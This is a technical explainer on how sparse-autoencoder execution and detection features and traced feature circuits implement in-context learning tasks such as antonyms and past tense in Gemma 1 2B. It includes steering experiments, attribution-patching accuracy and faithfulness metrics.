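$$M(t, f) = \frac{L_{steered}}{L_{zero}}$$

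A ratio of 1 means that the feature made no difference, and a lower ratio means that it helped. The strength of 15 came from preliminary runs with execution features picked by hand for all the tasks. A single strength may not suit every feature, since some may naturally work at higher or lower activations than others. It would be useful to compare 15 with the activation that each feature reaches on the arrows of real few-shot prompts.

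Single features lowered the loss. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that a task vector generally contains just a few features that improve performance on its task, and that the rest have much weaker and less specific effects. These weaker features serve as a rough control, because they would have helped as much as the execution features if any push of strength 15 at the arrow improved the answers.

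The researchers report that one feature recovers part of the whole task vector's effect, but they give no average. They present the ratios as heatmaps, and the main one rescales the results within each task, so readers can't tell from it what share of the effect a feature recovers. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* describes an earlier version of the experiment on the same model, with a strength of 20, in which one feature recovers "some of the task vector performance". For most tasks in that experiment, only one feature lowered the loss a lot.

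In the first experiments on Phi-3, steering with a single task-related feature almost matched steering with the SAE's full reconstruction of the task vector. That reconstruction was a weak baseline, so the result mainly suggests that its other features together added very little.

A single feature might be less effective than the whole task vector for several reasons. A task can have more than one execution feature, and Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several competing ones. For translation from English, a single feature is not enough even in principle. Feature 26987 is active where a text switches from English to another language, for instance before the Japanese name in a passage about "The Judgment Staff". Translation into French, Spanish or Italian requires such a switch, but the feature doesn't determine which language follows. In the cleaned task vectors, it appeared with features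 that are active on foreign text, which the researchers believe supply the target language.

### Lower loss and correct answers

All these results are about loss. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured accuracy only in a separate experiment, in which they subtracted features from few-shot prompts. So the positive steering experiments show that a feature makes the correct answer more probable, but not how often the model would give it.

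Because the loss is a negative logarithm, one can turn the ratio $M$ into a probability:

$$p_{steered} = (p_{zero})^M$$

For an average over 32 pairs, $p$ is the geometric mean of the 32 probabilities. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 without steering. The table gives the probability after steering for a few ratios:

| Ratio $M$ | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
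| 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |

In this example, halving the loss raises the probability only to 0.032. If the initial probability were 0.1, halving the loss would raise it to 0.32, which might well be enough to make the answer the model's most likely output. The same loss ratio can therefore correspond to success on one task and failure on another.

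This gap between promoting an answer and giving it is large in practice. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes an experiment on GPT2-Medium, an older and smaller model. The experiment takes the output of one MLP layer while the model completes a text, for example by naming a capital, and inserts it while the model processes a new word without any cue to the task. The insertion strongly promoted the intended answer in every setting, but the answer became the model's top choice in only 21.3% of cases for capitals, 53.5% for putting a word in capital letters, and 7.8% for the past tense.

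Even a whole function vector does not always produce the right answer. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, the model gave the right capital 83.2% of the time, the right antonym 48.2% of the time, and the right past tense only 19.7% of the time.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, got far better results for the past tense, with accuracies between 82.3% and 98.2% at the best layer and strength on six models with seven to nine billion parameters. His vectors are the difference between the average residual stream on prompts with demonstrations and on prompts without them. His prompts also name the task, as in "What is the past tense of" a given verb, so the unsteered model already has an instruction to follow. Steering worked well on most of the tasks that the model already did well without it. A bare "walk →" contains no such instruction,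 so these figures are a poor guide to what a single feature could do in Gemma 1 2B.

### Does the feature encode a conversion or a kind of output?

*Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* argues that the past-tense feature should be labelled "predict past simple next" rather than the more obvious "convert the present tense to the past". The passages that activate the feature most are places where a past-tense verb is likely to come next, not pairs like "walk, walked".

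Gerund feature 15554 supports the same reading. In most of its published examples, "and" or "or" joins two gerunds, as in "traveling and visiting". The text contains no present-tense verb for the model to convert. The feature is active between the two gerunds, where the first makes a second likely. A few-shot prompt for the gerund task is similar, because every earlier answer is a gerund and the next one should be too.

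The researchers themselves raise the obvious objection that web text may hardly ever list present-tense verbs with their past tenses. If so, the sample would contain few real examples of the conversion, and even a feature that stood for it would have its strongest activations on looser matches. Those passages would look the same whether the feature stood for the conversion or for the form of the next word.

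Features for the form of the next word also appear outside in-context learning. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects in sentences that begin like "The boys that the mother". One feature at the subject represents "plural noun", and another at the final token represents "say a plural verb". One attention head linking the two positions contributes 56% of the second feature's value. The second feature determines the verb's form, but the rest of the model has to determine which verb to use. The past-tense feature might work similarly on "walk →", setting the tense while the query supplies the verb.

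This reading works less well for antonyms. Past-tense verbs are a class of words, but almost any adjective is the opposite of something, so a word is an antonym only in relation to another word. Feature 11618 must therefore encode a relation, something like "the opposite of the last item comes next". The feature does not contain the item, because its direction is the same after "hot and" as after "northern and". The later layers have to combine the feature with the item.

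The profession feature, 13458, doesn't fit a simple class of outputs either. The passages that activate it suggest that it means "an occupation comes next". But in the 2024 experiments on Gemma 1 2B, it also lowered the loss on other tasks where the answer is a property of a person, and a feature that only promoted occupations shouldn't help the model name someone's language. The researchers took this as a sign that the feature has a broader use than recalling professions. Perhaps it means "a fact about this person comes next". Execution features may well differ in what they encode, so the evidence for the past-tense feature doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

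### Does the feature push the answers directly?

In both readings so far, the feature acts as a kind of instruction for later layers. It could instead directly raise the probability of every word that might be an answer. For example, a vector that made every capital city more likely would lower the loss on "France →" without helping the model connect France with Paris.

Making capitals more likely in general can reduce the loss only so far. Suppose a vector made 200 capitals equally likely, whatever the country. Each would have a probability of 0.005, for a loss of 5.3. If the correct capital had started with a probability of 0.001, the loss would have fallen from 6.9 to 5.3, a ratio of 0.77. A much lower ratio would mean that the model was also using the query. It could do that without the feature's help, though, since "France" already makes "Paris" more likely.

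Todd and colleagues tested the cruder explanation on whole function vectors. They first passed each vector directly through the model's final step and read off the most probable words. The past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs, such as "received", "changed" and "killed". The vector for country to capital gave capitals, while the antonym vector gave words to do with reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate". They then trained a new vector to match only the 100 most probable words, and a second one to match the whole vocabulary, and used these in place of the original:

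| Task | Original vector | Top 100 words | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

For capitals, the top words preserve most of the effect, though results varied a lot between runs. Knowing that the answer is a capital is apparently a large part of that task. For the past tense, neither copy works well, even though the original vector's top words are the right kind of word for the task. So the function vector carries something that this list of words leaves out.

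The test shows that the top words are not enough, but not that the vector encodes the conversion. A middle-layer state that means "a past-tense verb comes next" need not resemble the past-tense verbs themselves, because later layers still process it.

Nadaf found that vectors with a steering accuracy above 90% could still produce an incoherent list of words when he passed them through the model's final step. The vectors worked best when he added them in layers 2 to 8, but the answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. He concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than directions towards answers.

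Decoding results also depend on how much of the model one uses. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) adds ordinary attention output from an empty prompt to a function vector, then runs the sum through two of the model's layers before decoding it into words. The top five words for the antonym vector then include "opposite". Some other vectors instead give possible answers to their tasks.

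Whole vectors can also mix the relation with the form of the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), antonym function vectors from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed it towards French words almost as strongly, so they probably carried a general signal for a foreign language. This is a good reason to study single features, since an SAE might separate the antonym relation from the language. It also means findings about whole vectors don't automatically apply to the execution features inside them.

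### Tests that would separate the readings

The labels of execution features come mostly from the text that activates them, which is a risky guide to what the features do when added. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give an example from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. One feature is most active in passages where the model says it is not a person. Without steering, the model gave this disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they added the feature at a strength of 500, the model tended to answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At a strength of 1,000, the model no longer gave the disclaimer. Experiments that test only one strength, like the Gemma experiments at 15, can easily miss such changes.

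Translation features have a similar problem. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) finds 22 features in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, that recur in four translation settings. Only one in each model improved the translations in the large majority of 23 language configurations, according to COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. This is direct evidence that changing one feature can improve a model's output as well as its loss. But the other 21 in each model had looked just as relevant, so recurrence alone doesn't show that a feature will reliably improve translation.

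For the past-tense feature, one could start by looking at the model's predictions for words other than the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "walked" and "said" each have a probability of 0.002 after "walk →", and that steering raises "walked" to 0.04, which lowers the loss on the correct answer from 6.2 to 3.2. If "said" also rises to 0.04, the feature is promoting past-tense verbs in general, but if only "walked" rises, the model is using the query. The loss is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish them.

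Even the second result would be compatible with "a past-tense verb comes next", because the model might apply that instruction to the nearest verb. A better test would keep the form of the answer but change the rule, using demonstrations such as "dog → barked" and "bell → rang", where the input is a noun and the answer is the past tense of something it typically does. If the past-tense feature encodes the form of the output, it should be active on these arrows too, and adding it to a zero-shot "lion →" should make "roared" more likely. A feature for converting the present to the past should do neither, because the input has no verb to convert.

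Testing whether other features encode a rule might require invented words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) includes a task with fictional predicates such as "storpist". General knowledge doesn't help here, so the model has to find the link between two predicates in the prompt. A feature for the kind of word that comes next could at most narrow down the candidates in such a task.

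## How was the circuit around these features traced?

Steering shows what an execution feature does when someone adds it to a prompt, but not what activates it in an ordinary few-shot prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues also subtracted features at every arrow of prompts with 32 demonstrations. Accuracy fell, but the effects were much less specific to particular tasks than when features were added, and subtracting features with no special link to any task also lowered accuracy substantially. They concluded that steering alone might not be enough to explain in-context learning. They then traced a *circuit*, which is the features the model relies on for a task, across layers and token positions, and the connections between them.

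### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the method on Pythia-70M, a model with about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Gemma 1 2B. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and encode its activations into SAE features. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct becomes an extra *error node*, so that no information is lost.
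2. Estimate how much each feature affects the model's score on the task.
3. Keep the features whose effect is above a threshold. These are the *nodes* of the circuit.
4. Estimate the connections between the nodes, called *edges*, and keep the strong ones.

On sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance. A circuit of individual neurons needed around 1,500 of them to account for half.

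The effect in step 2 is the indirect effect, which Todd and colleagues measured for attention heads. If $a$ is the activation of some component, $a'$ a replacement value and $m$ the score, then

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) = m(x \mid do(a = a')) - m(x)$$

where $do(a = a')$ means running the model on the prompt $x$ while forcing the component to take the value $a'$. Marks and colleagues take $a'$ from a contrasting prompt if there is one, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher". Otherwise they set it to zero.

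Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature. *Attribution patching* replaces all these runs with a linear estimate:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

With $a' = 0$, the estimated drop in the score is the activation times the gradient. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

Suppose the score is the log-probability of "slow", and take some made-up numbers. One feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, meaning the score rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, so removing the feature should lower the score by 2. A second feature has a gradient of 3 but an activation of 0.2, so removing it should lower the score by 0.6. With a threshold of 1, only the first feature enters the circuit. A dense feature with an activation of 10 would also be left out if its gradient were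 close to zero.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues did the same for the residual stream and attention, but used transcoders for the MLPs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed transcoders for tracing circuits. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Only a few transcoder features are active at once, so researchers can follow the effect of earlier features through an MLP without analysing its many neurons. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two SAEs and a transcoder for each of 18 layers, 54 dictionaries in all, which took about a week.

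### Changes for in-context learning

The original method did not work on few-shot prompts as it stood, and Kharlapenko and colleagues made several changes.

When all the prompts follow a fixed template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at different token positions as different nodes. For other text, they add up a feature's effects over all positions and give it a single node. Few-shot prompts fall between these cases because their tokens have clear roles but not fixed positions. The fifth arrow might be the 20th token of one prompt and the 24th of another, since some words take up several tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore give each feature one node per token type and combine its effects over all tokens of that type. A feature that is active on both arrows and output tokens has two nodes, and one can be removed without the other. Grouping by token type also makes it possible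 to disable one task's circuit while testing the model on another task. The drawback is that the method can't distinguish a feature's role at the second arrow from its role at the last.

Kharlapenko's group also changed the score. The original method would count only the log-probability of the last answer, given everything before it. When the group tried this, features relevant to the task often received strongly negative effects on the earlier pairs. They suggest that the gradient may weaken as it propagates back to the earlier pairs, or that the last answer may depend more on copying, since few-shot prompts are repetitive and a model has many mechanisms for continuing a repeated pattern.

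They solved this by counting the answers of all pairs except the first. An execution feature on the third arrow mainly helps to predict the third answer. A score based only on the last answer would measure just the feature's effect many tokens later, whereas the new score also includes its immediate effect. Leaving out the first pair makes sense because no earlier demonstration shows which task to perform.

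The third change was to use zero ablation, which sets removed nodes to zero, whereas Marks and colleagues set them to their average values. Kharlapenko and colleagues justify this by the sparsity of SAE features, but there also seems to be a stronger reason. If an antonym feature has an activation of about 5 on every arrow of every antonym prompt, its average is also about 5, so mean ablation would barely change it and it would keep promoting antonyms. Marks and colleagues describe their fully ablated model as one that still has information about the task, but not about the specific input. A study of how a model works out the task needs to remove the task information too.

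However, zero ablation makes circuits larger. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a larger model, uses mean ablation for this reason. One of its tasks is to predict the output of Python code. Features for "this is Python" are the same in every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need them with mean ablation, but it would have to include all of them with zero ablation. By the same logic, the circuits in Gemma 1 2B probably contain features for the list format as well as the task.

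Finally, Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 17, the last eight of the model's 18 layers (numbered from 0). Earlier layers mostly process information about individual tokens, and the estimates of indirect effects are worse there. Marks and colleagues also left out early layers, but only two of six. The circuit therefore starts more than halfway through the model and covers only the later stages of in-context learning. It can include a feature that is active on "cold" because "cold" completes a pair of opposites, but not the earlier processing that identifies "hot" and "cold" as opposites.

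### How much performance does the circuit preserve?

The measure of success is *faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ the score after removing every node outside the circuit, and $m(\emptyset)$ the score after removing all nodes. If these are −1, −3 and −6, faithfulness is $(-3+6)/(-1+6) = 3/5 = 0.6$. The ideal value is 1.

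The same formula applies to the opposite test, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else. The ideal is then 0, since a model without the circuit should do no better than one without any nodes. If the example model scored −5 without the circuit, the value would be 0.2, meaning that the nodes outside the circuit could still recover a fifth of the performance gap between a model without any nodes and the full model.

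Kharlapenko and colleagues chose the nodes on one batch of prompts and measured faithfulness on another batch from the same task. Circuits with 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6 across tasks. When the researchers ablated only layers 11 and 12, around 10 to 60 nodes were enough to reach the same score.

Five hundred nodes over eight layers average about 63 per layer, while 10 to 60 nodes over two layers average 5 to 30. One likely reason for the difference is that losses accumulate. If each layer loses a little of the information, the last layers receive badly damaged input, so every layer needs more nodes to reach the same final score. Information that must pass through all eight layers also needs a node in each residual-stream dictionary, so one concept can account for many of the 500 nodes.

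In the opposite test, Marks and colleagues could destroy Pythia's performance by removing a few nodes, or tens at most, but in Gemma 1 2B they had to remove several hundred. Gemma may have several ways of carrying out a task, so that other nodes take over when the strongest are removed. This would fit with the competing execution features that Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw. A feature near the top of the list can therefore be important in the intact model without being indispensable.

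Kharlapenko and colleagues note that a faithfulness of 0.6 matches the harder cases in the original work, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the two groups used different kinds of ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how one ablates. They argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. With mean ablation, a circuit only has to supply what varies between prompts, whereas with zero ablation it also has to supply the format and the task, which makes 0.6 harder to reach.

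As with the steering results, a large gain in log-probability doesn't guarantee correct answers. In the worked example, the probability of the correct answer is 0.37 for the full model (a log-probability of −1), 0.05 for the circuit (−3) and 0.002 for the empty baseline (−6). The circuit makes the correct answer about 20 times more likely than the baseline does, but the full model makes it another seven times more likely. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 could therefore still give the wrong answer most of the time. The score is evidence that the circuit contains a substantial part of what the model uses from layer 10 onwards, but not that the circuit can do the task by itself.

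The circuits that people read are smaller than the one that reaches a faithfulness of 0.6. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for one of their grammar circuits until only 86 nodes remained, and its faithfulness was 0.21. Kharlapenko and colleagues likewise illustrate their method with a small part of the antonym circuit, chosen for its high indirect effects. A person can check a few dozen nodes, but those nodes explain much less of the model's behaviour than the full circuit does.

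Error nodes also make the 0.6 figure harder to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, include them among the candidate nodes. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* objects that this can reward bad SAEs, because the less an SAE reconstructs, the more information goes into a single uninterpretable node. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted Pythia. If Gemma's circuits also depend on such nodes, part of the 0.6 comes from activity that the features don't explain.

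### How accurate are the estimated effects?

The circuit depends on the linear estimates, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and the log-probability of the right answer rises steadily from −4 to −1 as the activation goes from 0 to 3, then stays flat. At 4 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but removing the feature would lower the log-probability by 3. Marks and colleagues reduce this problem with *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient at ten points between the original value and the replacement. Here, the gradient is 1 over three quarters of the path and 0 over the rest. The average of 0.75, times the activation of 4, gives the correct effect of 3.

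Kharlapenko and colleagues' published algorithm uses only the gradient at the original activation. They tested its estimates by disabling nodes one at a time and correlating the measured effects with the estimated ones. This was feasible because combining tokens of the same type leaves each layer with a limited number of active nodes. To save more time, they checked only input, output and arrow nodes.

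The correlation was fairly low before layer 6. For attention and transcoder nodes, it became adequate only in the last third of the model, from about layer 12. Marks and colleagues had trouble mainly in the first layers of Pythia. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the quality of their SAEs, the harder tasks or the pooling over token types might explain the difference. Their simpler gradient may also have contributed.

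Starting at layer 10 avoids the worst estimates, but the search still includes attention and MLP nodes in layers 10 and 11 whose estimates are unreliable. This is a problem in these layers because attention has to carry information from the demonstrations to the arrows, and the execution features the paper studies are in layer 12.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways attribution patching can make important components look unimportant, and proposes a fix for each. The first occurs when attention is saturated. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a tiny change hardly affects it, even though a large change might redirect it completely. The second occurs when large positive and negative effects almost cancel out. These failures could explain the weak estimates in Gemma 1 2B, but nobody has shown that they do.

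Correlation is also a lenient test, since estimates that were all twice the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them. That kind of error wouldn't change the choice of the top 500 nodes, which depends only on ranking, but the estimated sizes need more caution. In a test on connections rather than features, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak relation between estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been.

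Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for a given component tend to recur from prompt to prompt. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. They propose measuring some effects exactly and using the errors found there to correct the other estimates. On single prompts in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. For the in-context circuits, an even simpler remedy may be to rank the input, output and arrow nodes by the effects measured when disabling them one by one to check the estimates.

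Bad estimates can't inflate the faithfulness scores, because those come from removing nodes and running the model. But they do make the list of nodes less reliable. Some of the 500 may contribute little, and some important ones may be missing, especially among the attention and MLP features. A better selection would reach a faithfulness of 0.6 with 500 nodes or fewer, so 500 is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that reaches that score. If a feature isn't on the list, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

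### Why exact effects would not be enough

Even perfect measurements of single features can lead to a bad circuit. Suppose features A and B do the same job, and the score is −1 if at least one of them is present and −5 if neither is. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has an indirect effect of zero. A threshold would exclude both, and the resulting circuit would score −5. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that accurate estimates for separate components do not imply a faithful circuit.

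*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* tries to avoid this by choosing features jointly. It trains a *mask*, a set of on-off switches for the features, to reproduce the model's score with as few features on as possible. Compared with thresholding on integrated gradients, the masks gave more faithful circuits with fewer features for code prediction, subject-verb agreement and a task about choosing the right name in a sentence. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. On a task about looking up a key in a Python dictionary, thresholding did not reach 50%.

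These circuits are for different tasks, and they use mean ablation and only a few SAEs spaced about ten layers apart, so the numbers don't apply to the in-context tasks. But the comparison makes it plausible that much smaller circuits exist for those tasks too. If so, Kharlapenko and colleagues may have had to remove several hundred nodes to break a task partly because of how they ranked the nodes.

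### The connections between nodes

To find the edges, Kharlapenko and colleagues take the nodes with the largest effects in each layer and for each token type, and estimate how much earlier features contribute to the score through them. For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$, the estimate has the form

$$a_u \cdot \frac{\partial a_d}{\partial a_u} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_d}$$

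For example, if $u$ has an activation of 3, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.4 to the score, then the edge's strength is $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$.

This combines two linear estimates, and thresholds can make the first one inaccurate. Suppose $d$ has an activation of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.8. Removing $u$ lowers its input by 1.5, to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so $d$ switches off. Its activation therefore falls by 2.0 instead of 1.5, and the true strength of the edge is 0.8 if the second estimate is right. An upstream feature that keeps $d$ below its threshold would have no estimated connection to $d$.

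In the antonym example that Kharlapenko and colleagues publish, the edges run from one of the detection features this search revealed, which is active on output tokens, through a single attention feature to execution features on the arrows. This route is plausible, but Kharlapenko and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, did not fully ablate the edges. Their faithfulness test removes nodes and leaves every path between the remaining ones open, so a circuit with the right nodes and the wrong edges would get the same 0.6. The edges are therefore hypotheses about how the features interact. An edge can be tested by removing the feature at its start and measuring whether the feature at its end becomes less active. Kharlapenko and colleagues later did this for detection and execution features.

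## What do detection features respond to, and do they switch execution features on?

The circuit search also found features that Kharlapenko and colleagues call *detection features*, which are active on the token that completes an instance of a task, both in web text and in few-shot prompts. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym execution feature is active on "and", before the second adjective, and the antonym detection feature is active one token later, on "cold". In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the detection feature should be active on "cold" and "small", and the execution feature on the arrows.

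These are some of the detectors in Gemma 1 2B, with web passages that activate them:

| Feature | Label | Text in which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| 11050 | antonyms | "Soluble Fiber and 3 grams of Insoluble Fiber", "defensive positions and offensive positions" |
| 8446 | gerund | "by sending our help desk an email", "by adding a sentence" |
| 11459 | country | "Bulgaria's president", "Ireland's oldest" |
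| 31123 | translation to English | "Tres Fronteras (Three Borders)" |
| 7928 | switch from English to another language | "23 Minuten zuvor" on an English page |
| 26436 | journalist | "a technology journalist and consultant" |

Averaged over tasks, 96.8% of the detection features' activation mass is on output tokens, 3.2% is on input tokens and 0.0% is on arrows. Execution features have 89.8% of their mass on arrows. Part of this contrast again follows from the selection, since the researchers extracted these detection features from vectors collected at output tokens. Because detection features aren't active on arrows, they can influence the next answer only if attention heads move their signal to a later token.

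### Finding detectors by cleaning

A zero-shot prompt has no output token, so there is nowhere to add a detection feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore put a dummy demonstration, "X → Y", into the prompt and adapt task vector cleaning to it. For antonyms, they start with a vector averaged over the output tokens of few-shot prompts instead of the arrows. They add it at "Y" in prompts with "X → Y" on one line and a query such as "fast →" on the next, and compute the loss on the answer, "slow". The rest of the method is unchanged.

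The vector can lower the loss only if later layers carry information from "Y" to the final arrow. Layers 10 and 11 worked best, and performance declined notably after that. This would be expected if execution features form around layer 12, because a detection signal added later could not help build them. The researchers chose layer 11 for most of the analysis because it comes directly before the execution layer, with one round of attention and one MLP between the two feature families.

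In the group's first experiments, in 2024, vectors collected at output tokens usually had no effect until the researchers cleaned them, after which they often worked. This result is harder to interpret than the one for execution features. A task vector taken from the arrow tokens already induces the task, so cleaning only has to preserve that effect. With output-token vectors, the optimiser produces an effect that the original vector mostly lacked, so it could more easily rely on a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The indirect effects from the circuit search are better evidence of how the model normally works, because they come from ordinary few-shot prompts.

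Kharlapenko and colleagues also steered with single detectors at "Y", which lowered the loss too, mostly on the detector's own task or a similar one. For some features, this effect may not depend on task detection. Adding the journalist feature to "Y" probably makes later layers process the dummy pair as if it were "X → journalist". That is an ordinary demonstration with a profession as its answer, so it would make another profession more likely even if nothing in the model detects a task. Writing "X → journalist" in the prompt and comparing the loss with that from steering would test this explanation. It fits the antonym detector less well, since no word is the opposite of "X".

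### The antonym circuit

The antonym circuit that Kharlapenko and colleagues published illustrates this route. On the prompt "hot → cold, big →", it would work roughly as follows. Detector 11050 is active on "cold". At the arrow after "big", attention heads read from "cold" and write an output that the attention SAE represents with a single feature, which has a high indirect effect. That feature feeds execution features on the same arrow, some in the transcoder and others in the residual stream, and these make "small" more likely.

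Labelling feature 11050 took some guesswork. One of its passages reads "Target: $0.10 Long Term Target: $0.45", and the researchers assume the missing first words were "Short Term", which would make "Long" the antonym that completes the pair. The other passages, such as the one about soluble and insoluble fibre, make this fairly plausible. The connections rest on linear estimates, as described in the previous section.

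*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence that information collects at the answers of demonstrations before the model uses it. The study tested text classification in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with prompts that label reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", for example. Stopping the label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers a great deal. Doing so in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating random other words. In the deep layers, the attention that the final token paid to each label word predicted the answer with an AUC-ROC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

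In a further experiment, GPT-J processed the full demonstrations but then kept only its internal states at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:". Its accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.6%. When it instead got the same words as plain text, without those states, its accuracy was 40.8%. The states at the label words therefore hold much of what the model had gathered from the demonstrations.

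Kharlapenko and colleagues consider this work perhaps the closest to their own, with label words in place of output tokens. The two are more alike in where the information is held than in what it is. In classification, the right answer is usually one of the labels already in the prompt, so the model can find the matching label and copy it. In the antonym task, the answer "slow" doesn't occur in any of the demonstrations, so the heads must take something more abstract from "cold" and "small" than the words themselves.

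### Removing the detectors

To test directly whether detection features activate execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues took each task's strongest detection feature and strongest execution feature, judged by their steering effects. They removed the detection feature's direction from the residual stream, held the attention patterns fixed, and measured how far the execution features' activations fell. Removing a task's detection feature substantially lowered the activation of the matching execution feature. The translation tasks were so strongly linked that removing one task's detection feature also affected the execution features of the others. The link between detection and execution features was unusually weak for the person to profession and present tense to gerund tasks.

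The researchers do not explain these two exceptions, but their examples suggest some possible reasons. The strongest detector for professions is the journalist feature, which is presumably inactive when a demonstration ends in another profession, so removing it there would change nothing. For gerunds, the passages for detector 8446 nearly all have "by" before the verb, as in "by sending", whereas the execution feature was mostly active between two gerunds, as in "traveling and visiting", so the two features may correspond to different constructions. Kharlapenko and colleagues also often saw several competing detectors for a task, and another one could keep the execution feature active after the strongest is removed.

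The experiment also covers mismatched pairs of tasks, such as the country detector with the antonym execution feature. These pairs are a weak control, because the country detector is probably inactive on antonym prompts anyway. A fairer control would remove another feature that is equally active on the same output tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses similar matched controls at the final position of the prompt. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average.

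### What fixed attention leaves out

An attention head does two things, which the experiment separates. It decides how much weight to give each earlier token, and it copies information from the tokens according to those weights. Leaving aside normalisation, its output at an arrow $q$ is

$$\sum_p A_{qp}\, W\, h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the residual stream at token $p$, the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies, and the weights $A_{qp}$ sum to 1. Each weight depends on how well a *query* vector computed at $q$ matches a *key* vector computed at $p$. The copied content $W h(p)$ comes from the token's *value* vector.

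Since the key and the value both come from $h(p)$, removing a detector from "cold" can change both. With the weights fixed, only the change in content counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrow gives "cold" a weight of 0.4. The detector there contributes 5 units towards the execution feature and the rest of the stream contributes 10, so the head delivers $0.4 \times 15 = 6$. Without the detector, and with the weight fixed, it delivers $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. But if the detector was also what drew attention to "cold", the weight might drop to 0.1, and the head would deliver only 1. The full effect of the detector would be 5, of which the experiment would record 2. (The discrepancy could also go the other way, if the freed attention moved to a more useful token.)

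Because the attention weights are fixed, any drop in the execution feature's activation must come from losing something the detector supplied, not from the heads attending elsewhere when their input changed. But this also means the experiment can't show whether detectors help the arrow token attend to the right tokens.

In some tasks, holding attention fixed would hide most of the effect. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models of three to four billion parameters demonstrations that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for complaints. They then replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class but kept its label. This cut the correct label's lead in log-probability by 2.87. The keys at the label tokens in the upper layers, which act through attention, accounted for 2.35 of that.

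Labelling of this kind is a lookup, in which the model has to find the demonstrations that match the query and copy their label. Word-to-word tasks seem to work differently. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied five such tasks in Gemma 2 2B, a later model of similar size. They replaced the keys or queries that the final separator uses to read the demonstrations with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model wasn't favouring demonstrations that resembled the query. This result makes a lookup unlikely, but it doesn't show that detectors have no effect on attention, because the replacement keys came from valid demonstrations, on which any detectors would also have been active.

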